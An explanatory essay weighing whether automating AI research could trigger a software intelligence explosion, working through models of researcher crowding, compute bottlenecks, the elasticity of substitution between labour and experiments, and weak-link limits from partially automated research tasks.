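Suppose a thousand researchers start thinking and working ten times as fast, and their equipment speeds up equally. They duplicate each other's work as much as before, but they finish a year's work in about five weeks, so progress is ten times as fast whatever the value of λ. If λ is 0.5, having ten times as many researchers at the old speed would make progress only about 3.2 times as fast.

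The research equation needs a small change to reflect this. If N is the number of AI researchers and s is their speed, then

dA/dt = δ · s · N^λ · A^(1−β)

Many models combine the speed and number of researchers into a single quantity of research effort and apply λ to all of it, which undervalues speed whenever λ is below 1. The same mistake can occur with partial automation. If AI takes over the coding and every researcher finishes projects twice as fast, the team hasn't grown, so there is no reason to apply the penalty for crowding.

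A severe crowding penalty would therefore give a laboratory a strong reason to run fewer copies at higher speed. How far it should trade copies for speed depends on how much of a project's time is spent waiting for experiments. The table assumes that the laboratory has enough chips for 10,000 AI researchers at human speed, and that running one of them ten times as fast takes ten times as many chips. It shows the pace of progress compared with a single researcher at human speed, with λ = 0.5. In the last two columns, waiting for experiments takes up a tenth and two thirds of a project's original time, respectively, and faster thinking doesn't shorten that wait.

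| Copies | Speed | No waiting | A tenth waiting | Two thirds waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 316 | 166 | 45 |
| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 92 | 15 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10 | 1.5 |

If research were nothing but thinking, the laboratory should run a single copy as fast as it could. With a tenth of the time spent waiting, it does best with about 1,100 copies at nine times human speed. If two thirds of the time is waiting, speeding up the copies makes things worse, because the laboratory gives up many researchers and gains almost no time. (The figures leave out the chips for the experiments themselves.)

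Faster thinking eases one of Trammell's limits, coordination, because fewer researchers can do the same amount of thinking. It doesn't ease the other, because it can't shorten a training run. Adding more researchers makes coordination harder, but they can work on other projects while a run finishes. A forecast that gives only the size of the AI workforce leaves out information that could change the answer tenfold or more.

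### Three corporations

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Ryan Greenblatt tries to estimate the combined effect of researchers' speed and numbers without choosing an equation. His thought experiment compares three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of computing.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
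| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading laboratory | About the same as today's, after rapid hiring | As good as the world's best 100 |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical laboratory whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of work in a calendar year. Its chips run no faster than before, so for these researchers, having ten million chips for one calendar year is like having 200,000 chips for 50 years.

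Most people can imagine losing time and staff more easily than gaining them. Greenblatt argues that if SlowCorp would achieve much less than NormalCorp, AutomatedCorp should achieve correspondingly more. By the same reasoning, anyone who thinks SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp should expect little from automation. In the discussion of the post, one defender of the argument said a software intelligence explosion looks likely if the acceleration is more than 15-fold.

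The equation with separate terms for speed and number gives a much higher figure. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many staff as NormalCorp, and they work 50 times as fast. With λ = 0.5, and ignoring both its better researchers and any shortage of chips, progress would be about 350 times as fast. Applying the crowding penalty to speed as well would reduce this to 50. Both figures are well above the bar, so if AutomatedCorp falls short, something other than ordinary crowding must be the cause.

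One of several objections from readers of the post is that the effects of losing and adding researchers need not be symmetrical. A laboratory normally divides its budget so that another dollar spent on staff does about as much good as another dollar spent on chips. Starting from that balance, losing most of the staff could be disastrous, while adding more could soon become pointless. In the CES formula, with equal weights for labour and compute and an elasticity of 0.5, cutting researcher-time to SlowCorp's level reduces research effort to less than a hundredth, but raising it to AutomatedCorp's level only doubles it. So even if SlowCorp would fail, the extra researcher-time at AutomatedCorp might not add much.

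The reply is that today's mix of people and chips is not a special point of balance. The computing power used in machine-learning research has grown more than ten-million-fold since AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom, and both researchers and computing power remained useful throughout. But that growth took over a decade, which gave researchers time to adapt their methods.

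Another objection also rests on adaptation. SlowCorp would do badly if it appeared in today's world, because current methods suit a laboratory with plenty of time and 2,500 chips per researcher. If time had always been that short, researchers would have developed training runs that finish in a day and programs that test thousands of settings automatically. SlowCorp would still lag, but by less than it first seems. A mature AutomatedCorp should be compared with this better-adapted SlowCorp, and nobody has much intuition about what that company could do. A new AutomatedCorp, by contrast, would be held back by methods designed for many chips and few people.

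The deadline may also distort people's judgement. A normal training run takes longer than a week, and 50 times as many chips can't shorten it enough to fit. SlowCorp might fail for that reason alone, and its failure would then be no evidence about the value of researchers. Greenblatt asks readers to ignore this difficulty, for example by imagining that SlowCorp's chips and networks are 50 times as fast. One reader found this impossible and proposed a different SlowCorp, with 200,000 chips that run for 50 years and a staff who come in for one four-hour session each year. Its staff have about as much working time as the original's, but its experiments can run between sessions, and the reader expected it to get much more done.

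The revised version is the fairer test because it changes only the researchers' time, not the experiments. It probably also lowers the expected gain from automation. The original thought experiment is useful mainly for exposing inconsistent beliefs, such as the view that today's laboratories badly need more good researchers but that millions of AI researchers would hardly help. That view is defensible only if its holder can explain why adding researchers would stop helping.

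### Measuring crowding with agents

Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period and measuring how much progress each group makes. His example is reducing the training time in the NanoGPT speedrun. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work or slow each other down. Researchers could then improve the agents' coordination tools and repeat the test, which would give the first direct measurement of how quickly this limit on useful group size rises.

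We can't distinguish a ceiling from a constant penalty by testing only small groups of agents. If λ is 0.5 and the agents' tools can serve at most 100 agents at once, tests with fewer than 100 agents would show the penalty but not the ceiling.

| Agents | Pace with a constant penalty | Pace with a ceiling at 100 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 |
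| 10,000 | 100 | 10 |

Results from a trial with up to 100 agents would fit both models perfectly, so finding the ceiling requires running enough agents to reach it.

The trial also has to separate crowding from the growing difficulty of the problem, as Trammell points out. In a fixed period, a larger group gets further and so reaches harder improvements, which makes its extra agents look less useful than they are. One solution is to record how long each group takes to reach the same training time. The groups will then have made the same amount of progress, so any difference in how long they took comes from their size. If a hundred agents get there in a tenth of the time one agent needs, λ is 0.5 over that range. Each agent would also need the same supply of chips in every group, or the trial would measure a shortage of computing power.

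*An apple picking model for AI R&D* argues that such experiments are unlikely to teach us much in the near term, because current models can't yet do every part of AI research. Once the agents have made the improvements they can make, their progress slows and adding more agents hardly helps. An observer could conclude that AI research has sharply diminishing returns, even though a model able to do all of the research might keep making progress.

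This objection is stronger against using the results to estimate β, which depends on how progress holds up over a long period. Measuring crowding only requires a problem on which a single agent can make steady progress throughout the trial, even if it reaches the target in a month. The result would apply to that kind of problem and that generation of agents, so researchers would have to repeat the trial with later models to find out whether the ceiling rises as fast as the AI workforce grows.

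## Testing whether thinking can replace computing power for experiments

In a software intelligence explosion, automating research gives a laboratory many more researchers but no more chips. Researchers often can't tell whether a machine learning idea works until they have trained a model with it. Automated researchers could waste less computing power than people do, but once their experiments were as efficient as possible, more thinking would add little, and progress would slow as each new idea took more experiments to find. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, calls this one of the strongest objections to a software explosion and then argues against it.

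### How the cap depends on ρ

The CES formula quantifies the objection. If experiment compute and labour start with equal weight and only labour grows, research effort can rise to at most 0.5^(1/ρ) times its starting level when ρ is negative. That cap is 32 times for ρ = −0.2 and 4 times for ρ = −0.5. If ρ is zero or above, there is no cap.

| ρ | Effort with 100 times the labour | With 10,000 times | With 1,000,000 times | Cap |
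|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | none |
| −0.1 | 7.7 | 36 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 6.0 | 15 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| −0.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

Davidson treats research effort as the pace of software progress, which assumes that λ is 1. If λ is 0.5, a cap of 32 on research effort becomes a cap of 5.7 on the pace. The cap also depends on the weight given to compute. With ρ = −0.2, raising that weight from a half to two thirds lowers the cap on research effort from 32 to 7.6, while reducing it to a tenth raises the cap to 100,000. Spending can suggest the right weights, because a laboratory that keeps its costs down spends on each input in proportion to what that input adds. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third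 of the cost of training a model. If most of the rest is spent on compute, a weight of two thirds may be closer to the truth than a half.

Sceptics have mostly taken ρ from other industries. Researchers at Epoch AI used a 2014 study of American manufacturing, which put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4. They argued that with an elasticity this low, a software explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson says economic estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which implies caps from about 2 to about 100.

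### Whether estimates from factories apply

Davidson points out that such estimates are hard to get right and often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. A software explosion would change the ratio by a factor of thousands or more, and nobody has tested the CES formula over that range. This is as good a reason to distrust a cap of 1,000 as a cap of 6, because a formula that fits small changes could miss a bottleneck that appears only after large ones.

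Studies that cover longer periods tend to find higher values of ρ, and a value of zero fits long-run economic growth well. Davidson cites Charles Jones's 2003 explanation that firms can't do much with extra workers at first, but over time they invent methods that make better use of them. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks, and then the short-run bottleneck would hardly matter. The comparison is weaker because an economy also builds more machines over decades, whereas here the stock of chips stays fixed. The researchers would also have to test their new methods on those same chips, so thinking faster would not speed up every part of the reorganisation.

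Davidson notes that, in the extreme case, enough AI researchers could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, so labour can in principle replace compute completely. But AI researchers themselves run on chips, and working through a multiplication in words takes far more computing power than doing it directly. The example shows that the formula fails at an extreme no laboratory would choose to reach.

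### Better researchers and other routes

Manufacturing studies measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey that asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times faster. That exceeds the cap for ρ = −0.4, even without AI systems that outperform people. If the guess is right, either ρ is higher than −0.4 or good judgement does something that extra workers can't. The second explanation is plausible because a researcher who picks the right experiment at the first attempt makes more progress with the same chips. However, the evidence is thin, because it consists of eight guesses from people who may overrate the importance of their own kind of work.

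Davidson also finds the low caps implausible in themselves. He can't believe that unlimited superhuman researchers would speed up software progress less than tenfold, and he doubts the cap is below thirtyfold. Such researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failing ones early, have better ideas and optimise every part of the software, whereas a washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities. He therefore thinks ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0.

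Some of these gains would run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that do a model's calculations on a chip. If kernels run at 50% efficiency, more thought can at most double their speed. A tenfold gain would therefore need several improvements that multiply together. Davidson concedes that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed, and nobody has measured the maximum.

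His last argument is that the CES formula treats research as limited by its scarcest input, when there may be several separate routes to superintelligence. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, build better tools around existing models, or have models generate their own training data. Each route would have its own ρ, and a laboratory could take the one that compute restricts least. This argument works if each route can go far enough without the others. Cunningham and colleagues model a case in which that condition fails. The compute needed to train a model has two equal parts, and AI can reduce only one of them. Even if AI eliminates that part, efficiency only doubles, and further gains require reducing the other part.

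### Counting experiments instead of chips

Davidson's most important reply is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of ρ. A software explosion then requires only that r be above 1, as in the standard model.

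This requires the computing power needed per experiment to fall about as quickly as the computing power needed to run an AI researcher. Suppose each doubling of software quality, A, multiplies the number of useful experiments by 2^κ. If κ is below 1 and ρ is below zero, experiments eventually become the scarce input, and the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λκ−β). Progress then keeps accelerating only if κ is above 1/r, the same threshold as for Trammell's ceiling on coordination. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, κ must exceed 0.67.

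A sceptic can argue that κ is close to zero because the experiments that matter are near-frontier ones, which use perhaps 1% as much compute as the laboratory's largest model. Better algorithms make both the experimental models and the largest model more capable, but the laboratory can still run only the same number of these experiments on its chips. It could get around this for a while by keeping its best model at the same level and using every gain in efficiency to reduce the compute each experiment needs. It would then have more AI researchers, but they would be no more capable than before.

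The two ways of counting also imply different histories. Suppose that research compute has grown ten-million-fold since AlexNet in 2012, that the number of researchers has grown a thousandfold, and that ρ is −0.4. If labour and compute have equal weight today, then compute was so scarce in 2012 that 1% more researchers would have added only about 0.02% to research effort, which is hard to believe given that AlexNet was developed that year. If they instead had equal weight in 2012, labour is the scarce input now, and a hundred times as many researchers would raise research effort about 70-fold rather than fourfold. Either way, a low ρ combined with a nearby cap looks doubtful when the input is raw compute.

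The argument is much weaker if the input is near-frontier experiments, meaning those close in size to the leading models. In earlier work on the returns to software research, Davidson himself conceded that more compute had not increased the number of these experiments, because the leading models had grown too. This was one reason he lowered his median estimate of r to about 3. He also thought researchers might have been making the easy improvements available at each new scale of hardware, which they couldn't keep doing if the hardware stopped growing.

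In the 2025 note, he answers that the near-frontier argument implies algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past decade, which it did not. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments must have fallen. But the number at each leading laboratory may not have. A company that raises its spending from $1 million to $100 million per model can still spend another $50 million on 500 experiments at a thousandth of full size. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% would have been enough for 900 experiments at a hundredth of the size of those runs. Steady progress is also weak evidence against the near-frontier argument if growth in compute produced part of that progress.

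Davidson puts the chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. He defines an explosion as a gain of at least five orders of magnitude in effective training compute in under a year, without additional hardware. He expects compute to limit progress only in the late stages, since he sees little difference between a ρ of −0.2 and a ρ of zero until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. But the formula gives a clear difference after only 1,000-fold growth in labour, when research effort is 32 times its starting level if ρ is zero and 10 times if ρ is −0.2.

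### What four laboratories bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of this elasticity from AI laboratories' own choices. Compute has become much cheaper relative to researchers, and how a laboratory responds to such a change shows how easily it can replace one with the other. If laboratories choose the cheapest mix of inputs, the CES formula implies that

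ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/p) + constant

If the wage (w) doubles relative to the price of compute (p) and a laboratory responds by doubling its research compute (K) per employee (H is the number of staff), the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 1. If compute per employee more than doubles, σ is above 1 and compute and staff are substitutes. If it rises by less, σ is below 1 and they are complements.

The data cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. Whitfill and Wu report 27 observations, each for one company in one year, although these periods add up to only 25. Their baseline estimate of σ uses research compute as the input. A second estimate uses the number of near-frontier experiments, which they calculate by dividing research compute by training compute. The table gives their main results and robustness checks, with standard errors in brackets.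 Except in the last row, the standard errors allow for errors in the data. Without that allowance, the standard errors of the main estimates are 0.34 and 0.18.

| Version | Labour and compute | Labour and near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
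| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Adjusted for other causes, using local wages | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

An elasticity of 2.58 implies a ρ of about 0.6, so there would be no cap. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labour adds nothing unless the number of experiments also rises. Even at 0.74, two standard errors above the estimate, the cap with equal weights would be only about 7.

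A made-up example shows how the same purchases can give such different values of σ. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a laboratory responds by using 100 times as much of it per researcher. Compute per researcher has risen by the square of the price change, so σ is 2. But suppose the laboratory's largest model also takes 100 times as much compute to train. A near-frontier experiment now costs ten times as much relative to wages, yet the laboratory runs as many per researcher as before. It hasn't replaced any of them with labour, so σ for near-frontier experiments is zero.

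Whitfill and Wu caution that it isn't obvious which version is right, that the data are unreliable, and that four companies over a few years are a small sample. Their headcounts include staff who don't do research, and they pieced together many of the wages from job advertisements and salary websites. They treat all labour as equally good. The companies' choices may have affected prices as well as the other way round, although using local wages to correct for this changed little.

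The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu had one press report, that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company in every year. They acknowledge that this assumes a constant number of near-frontier experiments, which could make the second estimate badly wrong. If research compute is always a third of training compute, controlling for training compute also leaves only headcount to explain. The second estimate therefore measures whether companies hired differently when prices changed, and contains no independent information about how many experiments they ran.

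The baseline has problems too. Whitfill and Wu point out that if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation should not have changed the result. They describe the robustness checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, but calculating compute prices differently lowers the baseline estimate to 0.89, and a value below 1 indicates complements. With equal weights, that would imply a cap of about 300, though the estimate is within one standard error of 1, where there is no cap.

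The estimate of 2.58 would also be too high if software reduced the cost of an experiment. Compute would then have become cheaper in practice than its price suggests, and laboratories would have responded less strongly than the estimate implies. If software contributed as much to the fall in cost as chip prices did, the estimate would drop to about 1.8. This correction can move the estimate closer to 1 but never below it.

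Whitfill and Wu also work out what each case means for a software explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion requires the usual condition, that r exceeds 1. If σ is 1, there is no cap, but better software increases only the labour input to research. If labour and experiments have equal shares, r has to exceed 2, so the earlier example of λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, where r is 1.5, would no longer explode. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to become easier to find as technology advances, which they consider fairly implausible. These conditions assume that better software leaves the experiment input unchanged, which Davidson disputes.

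### Whether small experiments predict large results

The choice between the two columns depends largely on whether results from small models carry over to large ones. If they do, a laboratory can run many useful experiments on a fixed stock of chips, and the baseline is closer to the truth. If an idea's value can be seen only in models near full size, near-frontier experiments are the right input.

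*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, gave some support to testing algorithms in small experiments. They fitted statistical models to the results of hundreds of language models and found hardly any sign that better algorithms had changed the scaling exponents, which determine how quickly a model's error falls as it gets more parameters or data. If two methods have the same exponents, the relative advantage of one over the other is the same at every size, so a small experiment is enough to measure it.

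Gundlach and colleagues disagree. Ho's team had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, Gundlach's team could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, even after adding published estimates for improvements they hadn't tested themselves. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, which they attribute to a difference in scaling exponents. When they extrapolate to a typical large training run of 2023, the total gain is about 3,360-fold, and two changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. Switching from the LSTM to early Transformers contributed 352-fold, and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and training text contributed 3.7-fold. The other changes they tested seemed to give the same gain at every size, so testing them takes little compute, but they added little to the total.

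If this is right, much of what looked like algorithmic progress came from using the same few inventions at larger and larger scale, and that part would stop if compute stopped growing. The measured rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of growing modern models improves by 63% a year relative to an LSTM with the same compute. Relative to a standard Transformer, the same models have a constant twofold advantage, so their rate of improvement is zero.

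However, the evidence for this comes from small experiments. The largest model Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million parameters, and the 352-fold gain is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude of compute. If the extrapolation is sound, a laboratory could have found the Transformer's advantage in the same way, by training both designs at several small sizes and comparing how fast they improved. If it isn't, the 88% is doubtful too. The result therefore suggests that a test at one small size can be badly misleading, which is less than the sceptic needs, because a series of small tests may still be reliable.

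Even a series of experiments can mislead. In an influential 2020 paper, Jared Kaplan and his colleagues advised developers to put most of their extra compute into larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. Later research traced Kaplan's error to three causes: the models were too small, the parameter count was incomplete, and the warm-up at the start of training had a fixed length. More compute would have helped with the first, but better researchers might have caught the other two without it.

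Gundlach and colleagues warn that some inventions may even hurt performance in small models and help only in large ones. A laboratory with limited compute would discard such inventions. They also admit that LSTMs might have scaled better with more careful tuning and that they did not run experiments on training data.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 pre-training innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would still have been possible if no developer had used more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or more than eight H100 chips at a time. This is compatible with Gundlach's result. Barnett counts every innovation equally, while Gundlach's team weights them by the compute they saved, so half of the innovations could easily have brought much less than half of the gain.

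Barnett also finds that the compute behind the more resource-intensive innovations doubled each year. Gundlach and colleagues cite growth of 4.1-fold a year in the compute budgets of notable models. On these figures, the fraction of a full training run that even these innovations needed has roughly halved each year, which supports Davidson's view. But if the stock of chips were fixed and the requirement kept doubling, a laboratory could run only half as many such experiments each year as the year before. Developers may have used more compute simply because they had it, though, and nobody has separated how much these innovations needed from how much developers used.

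Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version of the problem, in which a model's capability equals T multiplied by the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A to 1,000 has no further effect until the laboratory has more chips for training.

They also give the best reply, which is that developers may have invented methods that suit large scale because their compute kept growing and they had no reason to look for others. On fixed hardware, they might look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university researchers already do. Cunningham and colleagues mention that algorithmic progress cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. That progress is fast,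 but sustaining an intelligence explosion would require getting ever more capable models out of the same chips, which is harder than matching a 2019 model with less and less compute.

### Testing a large change in labour

There seems to be no newer estimate of the elasticity. In October 2026, Tadepalli still cited Whitfill and Wu for the possibility that experiment compute is a strong complement to labour. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call the 2025 findings inconclusive, partly because it is still unclear whether larger training runs require larger experiments.

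One proposed experiment would have laboratories give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, then compare the results. Using AI labour instead of human labour would make this cheaper. The cheapest option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But the formula with equal weights shows that doubling is too small a change to settle the question.

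| Elasticity | Effort with twice the labour | With 10 times | With 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.5 | 1.47 | 4.6 | 35 |

No manager could reliably tell a gain of 33% from one of 47%. A trial that gave some teams 100 times as much AI labour could easily distinguish the two cases, provided that the coordination tools could handle that many agents and the teams had time to adapt their methods. The trial would also have to measure each team's improvements in a large model, because a team with few chips might find many gains that hold only in the small models it tested.

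## Finding the research tasks that AI does not yet do

A laboratory with millions of AI researchers and plenty of chips for experiments could still depend on people for part of the work. If AI writes and runs all the code but people decide which projects to pursue, no project can start until someone has chosen it. Economists call tasks that hold up the others in this way weak links. When tasks complement each other, so that more of one can't make up for less of another, the tasks that people still do eventually limit the speed of the whole, however fast AI does the rest.

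### Steady growth from partial automation

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) models AI as a process in which machines replace people at a growing range of tasks. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?* explains what this means for research with a simplified example. Technology advances in steps, and each step requires twice as many years of inventors' work as the one before. The number of inventors doubles every century, so each step takes a century.

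Now suppose machines take over 2.3% of the remaining tasks each year, and the inventors who did them move to the tasks that are left. Labour per remaining task then grows by 3% a year, 2.3% from automation and 0.7% from population growth. It doubles every 23 years, which is just enough to keep up with the rising difficulty, so each step takes 23 years.

Progress is more than four times as fast as without automation, but it doesn't accelerate. After a century, people do only a tenth of the original tasks, but a step still takes 23 years. The pace depends on how quickly machines take over tasks, not on how many they have already taken over. Progress accelerates only if machines do everything. In that case, if each step lets the economy build ten times as many robot inventors, every step takes a fifth as long as the last. Clancy thinks the model fits the computer age, when researchers handed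 one task after another to machines while overall growth stayed steady or slowed.

This result holds only if every task is essential. If a laboratory could make as many discoveries with fewer experiments and more data analysis, machines that only analyse data could speed up progress almost as much as machines that also run experiments.

The result also requires machines to take over a constant share of the remaining tasks each year, but better technology might speed up automation itself. Suppose the number of inventors is fixed, and each step automates a given share of the remaining tasks, however long the step takes. If that share is 50%, each remaining task gets twice as many people, and every step takes the same time. If it is 60%, each remaining task gets 2.5 times as many people, and every step takes 80% as long as the one before. An endless series of such steps would then take only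 five times as long as the first, although people would still do some of the tasks at every step. Partial automation therefore prevents an explosion only if the human share of tasks shrinks too slowly as technology improves.

### Why the last few per cent matter most

The table shows the most that AI could raise research effort if it did its share of the tasks instantly. It assumes that ρ is −1, as in Amdahl's law, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between tasks.

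| Tasks left to people | Maximum if staff are not reassigned | Maximum if all staff move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 5% | 20 times | 400 times |
| 1% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

Without reassignment, the maximum is 1 divided by the share of tasks left to people. Cutting that share from 20% to 19% raises the maximum from 5 to about 5.3, but cutting it from 2% to 1% doubles the maximum from 50 to 100. Two laboratories that have automated 95% and 99% of their tasks might look similar, but the second could eventually have five times the research effort of the first.

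The last column assumes that everyone is equally good at the remaining tasks and that people don't get in each other's way. In a laboratory of 1,000 people with 1% of tasks left, all 1,000 would be doing work that used to occupy ten. That might be possible for checking results. But if the remaining work is choosing the laboratory's next large project, the extra 990 people would probably add little, and the true maximum would be closer to 100 than to 10,000.

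### Three measurements for each field

According to Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), how much AI speeds up research in a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks between tasks, which he measures with the exponent ρ.

One of Jones's examples is the design of cancer drugs. Researchers have to identify the mutation behind a cancer and work out the structure and function of the protein involved. They then look for a compound that disrupts the disease without serious side effects, and test it in cells, animals and people. The AI system AlphaFold predicts protein structures extremely well, but he argues that even radically improving such a narrow set of tasks does little by itself to speed up drug design as a whole. With a ρ of −1, if finding the structure had been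 a tenth of the work, doing it instantly would raise research effort by 11%, or by 23% if the researchers who had done it moved to other tasks.

His general calculations assume that a field spends a third of its research budget on machines, about the average in American and international statistics, and that it can move money to whichever tasks are slowing the work. With a ρ of −1, unlimited productivity at the tasks machines already do would make progress 2.25 times as fast. If AI also took over a quarter of the tasks people now do, progress could become at most 4 times as fast, and if it took over 90% of them, at most 225 times.

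These figures suggest that doing a wide range of tasks matters more than excelling at a few. For progress to become ten times as fast, AI has to take over roughly half of people's research tasks, however good it is. At 60% of tasks, the machines have to be about 100 times as productive as before, and at 80%, about 10 times.

Jones's evidence for a ρ of about −1 is a study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, in which −1 was the estimate for the median field. But the study measured how research output varies with the people on a team, and bottlenecks between people and AI could be weaker or stronger. Jones expects the strength of these bottlenecks to differ between fields. Superintelligent AI might speed up pure mathematics or software design enormously, because nearly all of the work is thinking, but have a modest effect on particle physics. AI research is somewhere in between,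 because most of it is software but testing the software takes many chips.

He also points out that ordinary benchmark scores are a poor guide to what AI adds to research, because they usually average over all the questions. Suppose an AI system is 100 times as productive as a person at nine equally important tasks and no better at the tenth. On average it is about 90 times as productive, but with a ρ of −1 it makes the whole project only about 9 times as productive. A more useful benchmark would break real research into separate tasks and show which ones AI can't do. PaperBench, a 2025 test, comes close, with 8,316 separately graded tasks drawn from 20 machine-learning papers.

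### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, measure how quickly machines have taken over tasks. They used Deep Research, an OpenAI tool that searches and summarises sources, to list the essential tasks in several American industries, including only tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could do in principle. They had the tool estimate how much of each task was automated at various dates. In private business as a whole, the average automated share rose from a third in 1950 to 81% in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. In the computer industry the rate was 4.2%.

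Jones and Tonetti assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks. Most studies put the elasticity between capital and labour below 1, and Jones and Tonetti treat those estimates as an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to prices by moving tasks from people to machines. As further support, they note that the share of business income going to information technology has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, even though computing power has grown enormously, as one would expect if extra computing soon runs into other limits.

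Weak links matter a great deal in their account of the past. If businesses had kept using machines only for the tasks already automated in 1950, productivity growth from then to 2023 would have been 87% lower, even if those machines had improved as fast as they really did. Most of the benefit came from using improving machines for more tasks.

Jones and Tonetti model an economy in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern of private business, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than under constant growth. (The gain was 19% in an earlier version of their paper, from January 2026.) If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks.

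The slow forecast depends on uncertain numbers. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback in a single figure, which must exceed 1 for growth to explode and is 0.95 for private business and 2.06 for computers. By their approximate formula, raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.5 would lift the figure for private business to about 1.3, enough for an explosion. The automation rate matters just as much, and it comes from an AI tool's judgement of what factories and offices were like decades ago. If the true rate were half as high, machines would have improved hardly any faster than people, and something else would have to account for past growth in the model.

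In their slower scenario, an economy that eventually automates everything and one in which 3% of tasks always need people have indistinguishable growth for 75 years. Steady growth today is therefore poor evidence about whether any tasks will always need people.

### Efficiency against capability

Tadepalli applies the weak-link argument to AI research and separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is the amount of research AI produces per unit of compute on tasks it can already do, so greater efficiency means a larger AI workforce. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. These meanings differ slightly from everyday usage. For example, a model that starts writing better code with the same compute has become more efficient, because Tadepalli treats doing a task better and doing it with less compute as equivalent.

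If only efficiency improves, research effort approaches a maximum like the one shown above. If only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more tasks, and research effort can't exceed the total of the human and AI workforces.

The table shows both limits for a laboratory whose 1,000 staff can move freely between tasks, assuming an elasticity of 0.5. The figures are multiples of what the staff could do alone.

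| Tasks left to people | AI workforce equal to 9,000 people | AI workforce equal to 999,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9 | 25 |
| 5% | 10 | 294 |
| 1% | 10 | 925 |
| None | 10 | 1,000 |

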